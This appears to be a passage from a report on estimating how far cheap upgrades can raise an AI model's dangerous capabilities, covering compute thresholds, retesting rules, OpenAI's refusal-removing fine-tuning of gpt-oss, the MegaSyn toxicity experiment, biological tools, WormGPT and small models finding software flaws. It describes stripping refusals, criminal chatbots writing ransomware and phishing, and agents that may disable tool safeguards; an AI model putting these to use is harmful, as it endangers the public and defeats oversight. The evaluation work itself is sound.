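In one case, a small GPT-3 model proposed 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second copy, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. The pair did better than a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 26 times the training compute.

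Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They used results from other papers, which often covered only a few sizes of model, so many of their figures are lower bounds. They sorted the upgrades into five types:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20× on facts and maths | 0.1% | Unchanged |
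| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9× on many tests | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding | An agent that tries, checks and revises its code | Over 10× on a coding test | None | 80× |
| Choosing among solutions | Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26× on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Data | Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

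Most of the upgrades studied had a gain above 5×, and each typically took a one-off amount of compute below 1 percent of that used in the original training. A 5× gain would make the example model, trained with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to one trained with 1.4 × 10^25. That is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but the threshold applies to actual compute, which would hardly change. At the 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the company spent about $2 million on training. An upgrade using 1 percent of the original compute would therefore cost about $20,000, whereas training a new model with five times the compute would cost about $10 million.

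The comparison overstates the benefit of upgrades, because most of them help with only some tasks, while extra training compute improves a model at almost everything. The model in the first row of the table had access to a translation system but got no better at translation. Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its results on a test of that skill as much as increasing its training compute more than 3,900-fold would have, but it didn't help on many other language tests.

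The measure is also unreliable when extra training compute barely helps with a task, because C′ is then enormous even if the upgrade achieved little. One extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million for a maths model, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that some of these estimates seemed implausibly high. If no model can do the task without the upgrade, as when the task requires running software, C′ doesn't exist.

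These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers routinely build several of the upgrades into the models they release, and a model that already reasons step by step gains little from an instruction to do so. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in newer models.

### Tools and scaffolds

Some upgrades don't change a model's parameters. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. They tested it on 3,900 questions about what people in a story know, believe and want. Each strong model had access to 195 other questions with answers and could revise its scaffold without limit. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 49 to 91 percent, and every strong model produced some improvement.

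The scaffolds improved the weak model's results mainly by sorting questions by type, handing unreliable steps to ordinary code, and forcing answers into the required format, rather than by making the model reason for longer. On one of the four sets of questions, the best scaffolds found rules that solved the problems almost mechanically. A jump of 42 points is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.4-mini had become more intelligent.

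An attacker who wants to carry out one kind of fraud thousands of times only needs a scaffold that works for that fraud. But the strong models in this experiment had practice questions with known answers, which gave them immediate feedback on what the weak model got wrong. An attacker gets similar feedback when attacking a test copy of a program, but much less when trying to deceive a stranger.

The weaker of the two target models gained more from scaffolding, perhaps because it had more room to improve. Davidson and colleagues found that some older upgrades worked better on larger models. Step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, and small models struggled to learn to use tools. Both findings can be true if code can replace some of a weak model's reasoning but the model still has to be good enough to do the rest.

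Even new instructions can make a model more dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model with no particular skill at hacking might gain some if someone includes the manual for a hacking program in the prompt. An evaluator should therefore give the example model the relevant manuals before deciding that it can't use a tool.

### Longer inference

A user can also let a model make more attempts or reason for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually lets a model match one trained with about 100 times as much compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute lets a model match one trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times as much compute.

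If this held for the example model, a thousand attempts at each task would make it equivalent to a model trained with 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, the gaming card could finish all the attempts at one task in about 14 hours. Such a large gain is hard to believe as a general rule, because the experiments used to illustrate the trade-off come from mathematics and coding, where it is often easy to check which attempt succeeded. A model that already reasons at length also has less left to gain.

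OpenAI found much less benefit when it tried to maximize the performance of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Taking the model's most common answer from several attempts did not improve its score on two biology tests. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts against a private copy of some software, but that many against a live system would probably attract attention.

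### Reasoning training

Reasoning training changes the parameters, and it has produced some of the largest improvements relative to the compute it uses. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on difficult maths problems. Epoch AI thinks the additional training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. However, OpenAI may not have built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also spends longer on each question, so training alone does not explain the whole difference.

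DeepSeek published a clearer case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with the raw version of its V3 model and trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, using only reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each answer a reward for being correct and for using the required format. The training procedure then compared each reward with the average for the group:

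advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 point and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the others. DeepSeek never showed this model a worked solution. The model learned to write longer working, check its steps and try other approaches because answers of that kind were more often correct.

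After 10,400 rounds of reinforcement learning and more than five million answers, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students. It reached 86.7 percent when it answered each question several times and DeepSeek took the most common answer. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese in its working and was weaker at ordinary writing. DeepSeek corrected these defects with further training for the released R1 model, but someone who wanted only correct answers could have used R1-Zero.

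Reasoning training for a narrow task can be much cheaper. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) applied the same algorithm to two open-weight models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 500 puzzles in which the model must draw a valid path. The runs took roughly 500 and 1,000 hours on A100 chips. If training time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a similar run on the example model would take 4,000 hours, or about $6,000 at $1.50 an hour.

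Hacking suits this method because a program can check whether an attack worked. GLM-5.3 is a worrying recent example. It differs from GLM-5.2 only in its post-training, yet it completed some of Irregular's multi-stage attacks while GLM-5.2 completed none, although the two models may have been tested on different sets of attacks.

### Specialist data and larger teachers

Fine-tuning on specialist data can make a small model unusually good at one subject. Davidson and colleagues describe Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific papers. The researchers kept the mathematical symbols that standard text-cleaning methods had been deleting. On the hardest maths tests, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter version of the model it was built on, which implies a gain of more than 67×. On easier tests the gain was about 5×. The fine-tuning used about 10 percent as much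 compute as the original training.

A model can also produce its own specialist data. In another experiment, small models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, software checked the solutions, and researchers fine-tuned the models on the correct ones. This used about 0.04 percent of the original training compute and improved the smallest model more than a 22-fold increase in that compute would have. The baseline models had not been fine-tuned for coding, so the method would help a modern coding model less.

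A model can be trained on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The table's figure of about 10× comes from Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers trained on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues did not know how much compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, so the true gain could be anywhere from 4× to 24×. Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest that regulators assume gains of up to 10×, but in the experiment they plot, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a gain of only 2.5×. If the example model was already trained on a strong model's answers, its owner should expect a gain of less than 10×.

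These methods can make a model worse at other things. Thomson, the legal and tax model described earlier, lost four points in coding. A model's score on a test of general ability could therefore fall while a dangerous skill improves, so evaluators should repeat the tests for each hazard after fine-tuning.

### A larger model or more hardware

An owner can enlarge a model by adding parameters, either new or copied from existing ones, and then training it further. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from random numbers. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this takes 20 to 76 percent less compute, an efficiency gain of 1.25× to 4.2×.

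Even with those savings, enlarging a model takes a lot of compute. If the owner of the example model doubled it to 64 billion parameters, training it on 15 trillion tokens would normally take 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the owner saved half of that, the training would take as much compute as the original model's did. The larger model would also no longer fit on the gaming card. Many of the reported savings come from experiments on much smaller models, so the actual savings at this size could be quite different.

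The most expensive route is to train the same design again with far more compute. OpenAI did this between 2019 and 2020, going from GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3, which had 175 billion and almost the same architecture. GPT-3 could learn many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Davidson and colleagues note that such examples helped smaller versions of GPT-3 much less, so anyone who had tested only a small version would have had little reason to expect this ability.

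Training the example model with a hundred times more compute would take 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP and cost roughly $200 million at the 2024 price. Only a large company or a government could pay for that. But if the new architecture works well, publishing the design would let any such organisation carry out that training run, even if the 32-billion-parameter model itself is harmless.

### Why the gains can't be multiplied

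Multiplying one gain for each type of upgrade in the table gives an absurd result, partly because researchers measured the gains on different tests. For example, using a calculator to improve a model's arithmetic doesn't multiply improvements in its answers to programming questions. The product would be 20 × 9 × 10 × 26 × 10 = 468,000, making the example model equivalent to one trained with 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP, 13,000 times California's threshold.

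Upgrades can also fix some of the same failures, in which case their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 tasks. It solves 60 with a search engine, or 65 after reasoning training. Adding both gains to the original score gives 85. But if 15 of the newly solved tasks are the same in both cases, the model will solve only 70 with both upgrades.

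The starting point matters as well. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) divides a model's final performance into three parts:

final performance = original performance + gain from fine-tuning + gain from reinforcement learning

The last term is how much reinforcement learning improves the fine-tuned model. Measuring its effect on the original model instead, and then adding the gain from fine-tuning, may count some of the improvement twice.

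Researchers rarely report both the separate and combined gains from upgrades, but DeepMind came close for AlphaCode, a programming model. Davidson and colleagues show that six successive changes took the share of problems solved from 6.7 percent to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and finally 12.2. Three of the changes lowered the score, although some of these drops may be chance. Together, the six changes improved the score about as much as multiplying the training compute by a little over 6 would have.

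Combining upgrades can occasionally improve a model more than their separate effects suggest. A scaffold for long attacks is useless to a model that fails at the second step, but may become very useful once reasoning training makes each step more reliable. Evaluators should therefore test likely combinations directly instead of calculating their effect from separate results.

### How a weak base model limits an upgrade

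Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. DeepSeek's procedure scores each of 16 answers to a problem against the group's average, so if all 16 are equally bad, the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is correct is 93 percent. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only 1.6 percent, and almost all the computing is wasted. An attacker can start with easier problems or supply worked solutions, but both take specialist knowledge.

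Other research also suggests that post-training depends heavily on what a model has already learned. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) interprets post-training as helping a model use its existing abilities to write down more useful information for its own later steps. Pistillo and Villalobos cite studies in which fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms but seldom created new ones. Most of those studies used small amounts of fine-tuning on narrow tasks, so they are weaker evidence about reasoning training on the scale of R1-Zero.

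A low score doesn't prove that the base model is weak. The raw DeepSeek-V3 model scored only 15.6 percent on the AIME, yet it had enough knowledge to reach 77.9 percent. One way to check for hidden ability is to let the model attempt each task a hundred times. If it occasionally succeeds, training may make it succeed reliably. If it never succeeds, even with hints and good tools, cheap upgrades are less likely to make it dangerous.

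### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most developers test an open-weight model in the form they release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical experts, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

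The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and its scores on general tests did not drop. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, with a browser and a terminal. For comparison, they tested o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, and, in biology only, three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

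The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused and partly because of the training and the browser. It still scored below o3 on nearly every internal test, and about the same as o3 on average in tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, usually by a small margin. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, the level in its safety policy at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

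Cybersecurity training made almost no difference. The model scored slightly higher on professional puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or misusing tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in those skills before the study began, so the model had largely received this upgrade.

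OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even when trained with OpenAI's own methods. OpenAI then released the model.

The study is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on the model's danger. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple scaffolds and a small amount of specialist data, and they acknowledge that scaffolds which delegate tasks to several agents have done better in other research. They also didn't fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. This strengthens the conclusion that its release added little risk, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion,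 and outsiders could not repeat the training with OpenAI's methods.

The negative result for cybersecurity may not hold for other models. A model with little reasoning training could gain far more from the same treatment, and open-weight models have since become much better at hacking without attackers having to improve them.

### Safety margins

Davidson and colleagues argue that evaluators should use the best upgrades available and then treat the result as a minimum, since people will discover better ones. To allow for this, a developer can require safeguards before a model reaches the level that would be dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes capability thresholds as the levels at which particular abilities would pose severe risk and require new protections. With a safety margin, the developer acts below that threshold:

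warning level = dangerous level / largest gain expected before the next test

Suppose evaluators believe that a dangerous hacking ability appears at an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company keeps the example model on its own servers and retests it before its effective compute has grown fourfold, the warning level is a quarter of that, or 1.25 × 10^25. The model, at 2.9 × 10^24, is well below this level. If the company releases the parameters, nobody can require attackers to submit modified versions for retesting, so the margin has to cover any improvements they might make. With an expected gain of 20×, the warning level falls to 2.5 × 10^24, which the model already exceeds.

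The calculation depends on an estimate of where danger begins, and nobody can estimate that so precisely. A developer can instead build the safety margin into the test. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model passed a task even if it succeeded only 10 percent of the time, and the warning applied once it had passed half the tasks. A model that fails nine times out of ten is of limited use to an attacker, but reasoning training or repeated attempts could make it much more useful.

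### When to test again

Anthropic's 2023 policy also required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Because the limit is based on effective compute, an upgrade that takes little compute can still trigger a test. For example, an upgrade that adds only 10 percent to a model's training compute passes the fourfold limit if it raises effective compute 5×. But someone has to measure the gain first. The three-month rule covers cases where nobody noticed an upgrade or people couldn't agree on its size. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but combining a capability trigger with regularly scheduled tests is still sensible.

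The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a simpler rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's legal duties for its modification if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the example model, a third is 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 670,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.3 million.

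A business can easily tell whether it has passed this limit, and most small firms that adapt a model will be far below it. But the limit is much too high to serve as a warning of increased danger. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used about a fifth of the original compute, and the upgrade to o1 probably needed less than a tenth of GPT-4o's. Another company making either upgrade to a downloaded model would have stayed below the one-third limit. The rule also can't be expected to catch criminals, who are unlikely to report their training runs.

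Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning toward the US threshold then in force once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. Using the scaling law by Hoffmann and colleagues, they calculated that 14.4 percent more training compute would reduce loss by 2 percent, the smallest improvement they could confidently detect. Under this rule, R1-Zero's fine-tuning would have counted, but o1's probably would not. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model no more per FLOP than pre-training does, the assumption that reasoning training has most clearly undermined.

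A threshold based on a percentage of training compute would miss a new scaffold or an internet connection, since neither requires training. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend a new audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's tools, access or safeguards. They would also repeat evaluations after changes to the system's standing instructions or the database it consults. To avoid testing almost continuously, a company could apply this strictly to new powers, such as permission to spend money, and run a short set of automated tests for minor changes.

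### Which upgrades should count

If an evaluator puts no limit on the upgrades a model may receive, almost every model looks dangerous. The example model's owner could make it a thousand times larger, replace all its parameters, or build a scaffold that sends every question to GPT-6 Astra. In the last case, the original model would contribute almost nothing, and a pocket calculator could count as dangerous by the same standard. A standard that classifies almost every model as dangerous doesn't help an evaluator decide which ones to restrict.

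The way to avoid this is to limit the upgrades by cost, skill and time. OpenAI's model card calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The range should depend on who might obtain the model and what they want. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, three illustrative budgets would buy the following amounts of training for the example model:

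| Attacker | Computing budget | Share of original training compute | Plausible upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, one week | $1,000 | 0.025% | Published scaffolds, repeated attempts, light fine-tuning |
| Skilled team, three months | $100,000 | 2.5% | Specialist data, a larger teacher, reasoning training on narrow tasks |
| Well-funded organisation, one year | $5 million | 120% | Large-scale reasoning training, enlarging the model |

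Hobbyists may be limited more by a lack of skill than by a lack of money, but an evaluator of an open-weight model should assume that they will eventually have any upgrade a skilled team is willing to give away. They are less likely to get upgrades that a government or criminal group makes for its own use.

The evaluator should also ask what each attacker could do with the same budget and a different model. If $100,000 would make an existing open-weight model just as good at hacking, releasing the example model adds little risk, even if the upgraded version looks alarming. By the same comparison, the example model adds no risk in the scaffold that sends every question to Astra, because any other small model would produce the same result.

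Limits of this kind still involve guesswork. In 2023, few evaluators would have included large-scale reasoning training among the upgrades they tested, and within two years DeepSeek had published a method. Computing also gets cheaper, so a small team may later be able to afford an upgrade that only a company can afford today. An assessment of reachable capability should therefore have an expiry date. Even if people have already downloaded the model, defenders can still use a new assessment as a warning.

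The company behind the example model hasn't said whether it used reasoning training or a larger teacher model. If it used neither, the model could probably be improved a lot cheaply, and today's test scores would be a poor guide to what a skilled team could get it to do. Before any release of the parameters, the evaluator should spend about $100,000 on removing the refusals and training the model to hack, do the same with the best existing open-weight model, and compare the two. If the company keeps the parameters private, the evaluator can start with a good scaffold and a hundred attempts per task, and agree with the company that it will request new tests after any reasoning training, any major new tool, or six months.

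## Small and specialised systems that the chatbot comparison misses

A comparison with a consumer chatbot works only if both systems can follow written instructions, and some hazardous systems can't. A program that designs molecules would score zero on a chatbot benchmark whether or not its molecules were dangerous.

A general-purpose model can also have a dangerous skill that barely affects its overall score. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to 50 subjects, and fine-tuning raises a model's score in one of them from 40 to 90 percent. The average rises by only one point. If the same fine-tuning lowers the model's score by two points in each of the other 49 subjects, the average instead falls by about one point. If the benchmark does not cover the dangerous subject, the overall score does not reflect the gain.

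Narrowness alone doesn't make a system dangerous. The small recursive models that solve grid puzzles are extremely narrow, but nobody can do much damage with a solved puzzle. The evaluator has to find out what the narrow ability is and what someone could do with it.

### A drug-discovery model with its scoring reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to explain how someone might misuse such software, and its staff ran an experiment. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, by the company's chief executive, Ekins, reproduces the 2022 paper he wrote about the experiment with Fabio Urbina and two other colleagues.

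The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores them using other models' predictions of their effects. It normally rewards a molecule for acting on a disease and penalises it for being toxic. The researchers changed the scoring so that it rewarded toxicity. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than those weapons.

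The machine was a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. If it ran at three trillion operations per second, a generous figure for a desktop computer of that age, six hours of work would take about 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP, about 45 million times less than the example model's training compute. This excludes the earlier training of MegaSyn, but the system would still have fallen far below any compute threshold in law.

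The experiment showed that the program was easy to turn to a harmful purpose. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the experiment did not show that they were as toxic as predicted. The researchers stopped before even narrowing down the list by computer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory might not be possible in practice. An attacker would still have to make, store and deliver the substance, and the experiment tested none of these steps.

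The experiment also did not measure uplift. The researchers recognised the known weapons by checking public databases, so those results contained no new information. The new candidates might matter more to a well-equipped government programme, but only if the predictions were accurate.

Much of the danger depended on who could change the scoring. Ekins suggested offering such software through a programming interface that returns only molecules with low predicted toxicity and limits how many a user can request. Someone with a copy of the code could remove both restrictions. The paper says that MegaSyn resembles freely available software, so restricting access to this one program would have achieved little. An evaluator should ask what a specialised system optimises and whether outsiders can change it.

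### Biological models and the lower compute threshold

Biological AI models learn mainly from data such as protein and DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein language model may have the same transformer architecture as a chatbot, but its tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains that these models let researchers replace some laboratory trial and error with predictions. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the worry about chatbots is mostly that they could help novices do what experts can already do, whereas some biological tools could extend what experts can do.

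These models need much less computation than leading chatbots. In early 2024, the largest model in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. This is about the scale of GPT-3, released three years earlier, and a fifth of the example model's training compute. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the top specialised protein models, which predict a particular property such as structure, used about a tenth as much compute as the top protein language models.

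The 2023 US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold of 10^26. The order's definition doesn't explain the lower figure, but an obvious reason is that the general threshold would not have covered any biological model then in existence. The compute of the top protein language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year, and at that rate it would have taken almost four years to rise from 6 × 10^23 FLOP to 10^26.

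The lower threshold would still have missed a specialised model trained with a tenth of xTrimoPGLM's compute. The rule would not have covered MegaSyn at any size, because MegaSyn learned from drug-like molecules and their effects, which are not biological sequences.

The word "primarily" created another gap. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences. At 200 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid, they would make up only 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14 percent, of a 10-trillion-token training set. A model trained on a set that included them all might be as good at biology as a smaller, purely biological one, but only the general threshold would apply to it.

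It is also unclear how well compute indicates the danger of biological models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that private datasets are becoming an important source of improvement. For example, Isomorphic Labs attributed large gains in its drug-design system to data and methods it has not released. Two models with the same FLOP count could differ greatly if only one developer had good measurements of what proteins do. A low compute threshold can still bring these models to a regulator's attention, but the regulator should also ask about the data.

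### What recent reviews of biological tools found

RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,131 AI tools for biology for a 2025 index (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They rated 57 of the most advanced on their misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 received a red rating, meaning high concern, and 15 an amber rating, meaning they should be investigated case by case. More than 60 percent of the red tools were open source.

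The researchers picked the 57 tools for their advanced capabilities, so the 13 (23 percent) don't show what share of all biological tools is highly dangerous. The index also combines hazard with access, so a tool could get a worse rating because its developer released it freely. The index is better evidence about which tools to test first than about how much harm any of them could do. Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools urgently and in more depth.

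Many biological tools are hard to use. A user may have to choose the right one, prepare the input, write some code and interpret the output. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI agents could take over much of this work. The combination could pose risks that neither the agent nor the tool shows when tested alone. The brief cites evaluations in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools, and experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a tool aren't enough because an agent may ignore or disable them.

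An evaluator can measure the combined effect of an AI agent and a biological tool by giving four groups of novices a harmless protein-design task. Suppose 2 percent succeed with neither system, 5 percent with only the agent, 4 percent with only the tool, and 40 percent with both. The agent alone adds 3 points and the tool alone adds 2, so separate tests would lead the evaluator to expect about 7 percent with both. The other 33 points come from using the systems together, an effect that separate tests could not reveal. These numbers are invented, and the brief describes its concerns as preliminary.

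Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes an August report in which RAND recommended restricting biological tools and datasets that also contribute to medical advances. A rule covering all 1,131 tools would burden a great deal of useful research, which is a good reason to identify the few that add most to what an attacker could already do.

### Criminal chatbots with alarming names

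Unlike a protein model, WormGPT 4 converses well but has shown little evidence of unusual ability, although its maker advertises it as "AI without boundaries". Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined it in November 2025 along with KawaiiGPT, a free rival.

The original WormGPT appeared in July 2023. Its creator reportedly built it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model, on data about malicious software. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as the example model. The makers of WormGPT 4 won't say which model they use, or whether they trained one or jailbroke somebody else's. According to Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts*, some underground tools appear to be repurposed commercial models. If WormGPT 4 only passes requests to another company's chatbot, that company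 could cut it off.

When Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a program to lock a victim's files, the tool immediately produced a ransom note and a working script, which Unit 42 describes as rudimentary. KawaiiGPT wrote a convincing phishing email and a script for moving between computers on a network, though Unit 42 says the script did not introduce hugely novel capabilities. Both tools complied with criminal requests, but Unit 42 reports no comparison with an ordinary model stripped of its refusals, so the results don't show that the tools are better at crime than such a model would be.

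Unit 42 nevertheless calls this kind of AI "sophisticated" and concludes that it has become a new baseline for digital risk. Its parent company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when people take the threat seriously. WormGPT 4's channel on Telegram, a messaging service, had 571 subscribers, but many of them may never have bought the tool or carried out a successful attack with it.

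Unit 42's case is stronger on access. WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month, or $220 for permanent use and the source code, and KawaiiGPT took less than five minutes to set up. A novice who can't find a jailbreak or run an open-weight model could use either tool to get help that a consumer chatbot would refuse. A skilled attacker would probably gain very little. To measure these gains separately, an evaluator should send the same requests to WormGPT 4, a consumer chatbot as sold, and a free open-weight model with its refusals removed. If WormGPT 4 does no better than the free model, its maker is mainly selling convenience.

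### Small models and the flaws credited to Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published examples of serious software flaws that the model had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis, and concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. Fort founded AISLE, a company that finds and repairs software flaws. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its system combines proprietary models with open-source ones that the company has fine-tuned, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

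Fort asked eight models to assess the piece of code containing one of Anthropic's main examples, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found the flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. The models differed much more on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only one, with 5.1 billion active parameters, fully explained it. Qwen3 32B, which is the same size as the example model, found the FreeBSD flaw but declared the OpenBSD code safe. General size and quality were poor guides to success on either task.

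*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes the main objection, which is that the models were told where to look. An operating system contains a huge amount of code, and finding the right function is much of the work. Fort acknowledges that he isolated the functions and often gave hints, and that the models had no tools. He also acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on their performance in a fully autonomous search. He replies that a good scaffold can narrow down the code, and that models this cheap could examine all of it.

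A search of all the code would work only if the models could also recognise safe code. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, they still reported a flaw, and only one model was right every time. In a program with 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model that always catches the flaw but raises a false alarm on 5 percent of safe functions would produce about 500 false reports and one real one. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code could be lower than in Fort's test, because a freshly repaired function looks a lot like a flawed one, but someone would still have to sort through the reports.

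Fort argues that this is why the surrounding system matters, and AISLE's own record is some evidence for his view. The company lists more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. But it used a range of models to find them, including some of Anthropic's, so the record doesn't show what a small model could have found instead.

His experiments also provide little evidence about Anthropic's main worry, that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working attacks. When he described the obstacles, several small models suggested plausible approaches, but he did not run any of their suggestions. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that small models can recognise some serious flaws in code someone has already picked out. To establish the broader claim, researchers would have to give the small models and Mythos Preview the same complete programs, without hints and with equal budgets, and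 count both confirmed flaws and false reports.

### Comparing a system with the best existing tool for its task

In each of these cases, a comparison with a general chatbot would have missed the hazard or exaggerated it. A specialised system needs a baseline that does the same job:

| System | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Molecule-design program | Freely available design software, with a harmless target |
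| Protein model | Older prediction software and ordinary laboratory screening |
| Criminal chatbot | Free open-weight model with its refusals removed |
| Small model that looks for software flaws | Existing code-checking software, on complete programs |

The evaluator should first define the task precisely, because "biology" and "hacking" each cover many skills. Specialists can then name the best tool people already use for that task, which may be an old program or a laboratory method with no AI. The evaluator should give the AI system and the existing tool the same inputs and budget.

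A good measure of a system that proposes candidates is how many experiments it takes to find one that works. If 2 percent of the best existing tool's candidates work, a laboratory needs about 50 experiments per success. If 10 percent of the new system's candidates work, the laboratory needs about 10. An evaluator can measure the difference on a harmless problem, such as designing an industrial enzyme, though the result may not carry over exactly to a dangerous one. The saving also matters only to people who can do the experiments.

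A system that only matches the best existing tool, or a chatbot, may still be unsafe. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with a capable AI agent operating each tool, because a system that only specialists can use today may soon have an interface that anyone can use.

The example model can hold a conversation, so an evaluator might not think to look for a specialised ability. Its 15 trillion training tokens could include every public protein sequence, which would make up about 9 percent of the total, and the announcement would look the same. The evaluator should ask the company what biological data it used and, if it used a lot, compare the model with a dedicated protein model on a harmless design task. For hacking, the evaluator should give the example model complete programs and check whether it finds more real flaws than existing code-checking software, with a manageable number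 of false alarms.
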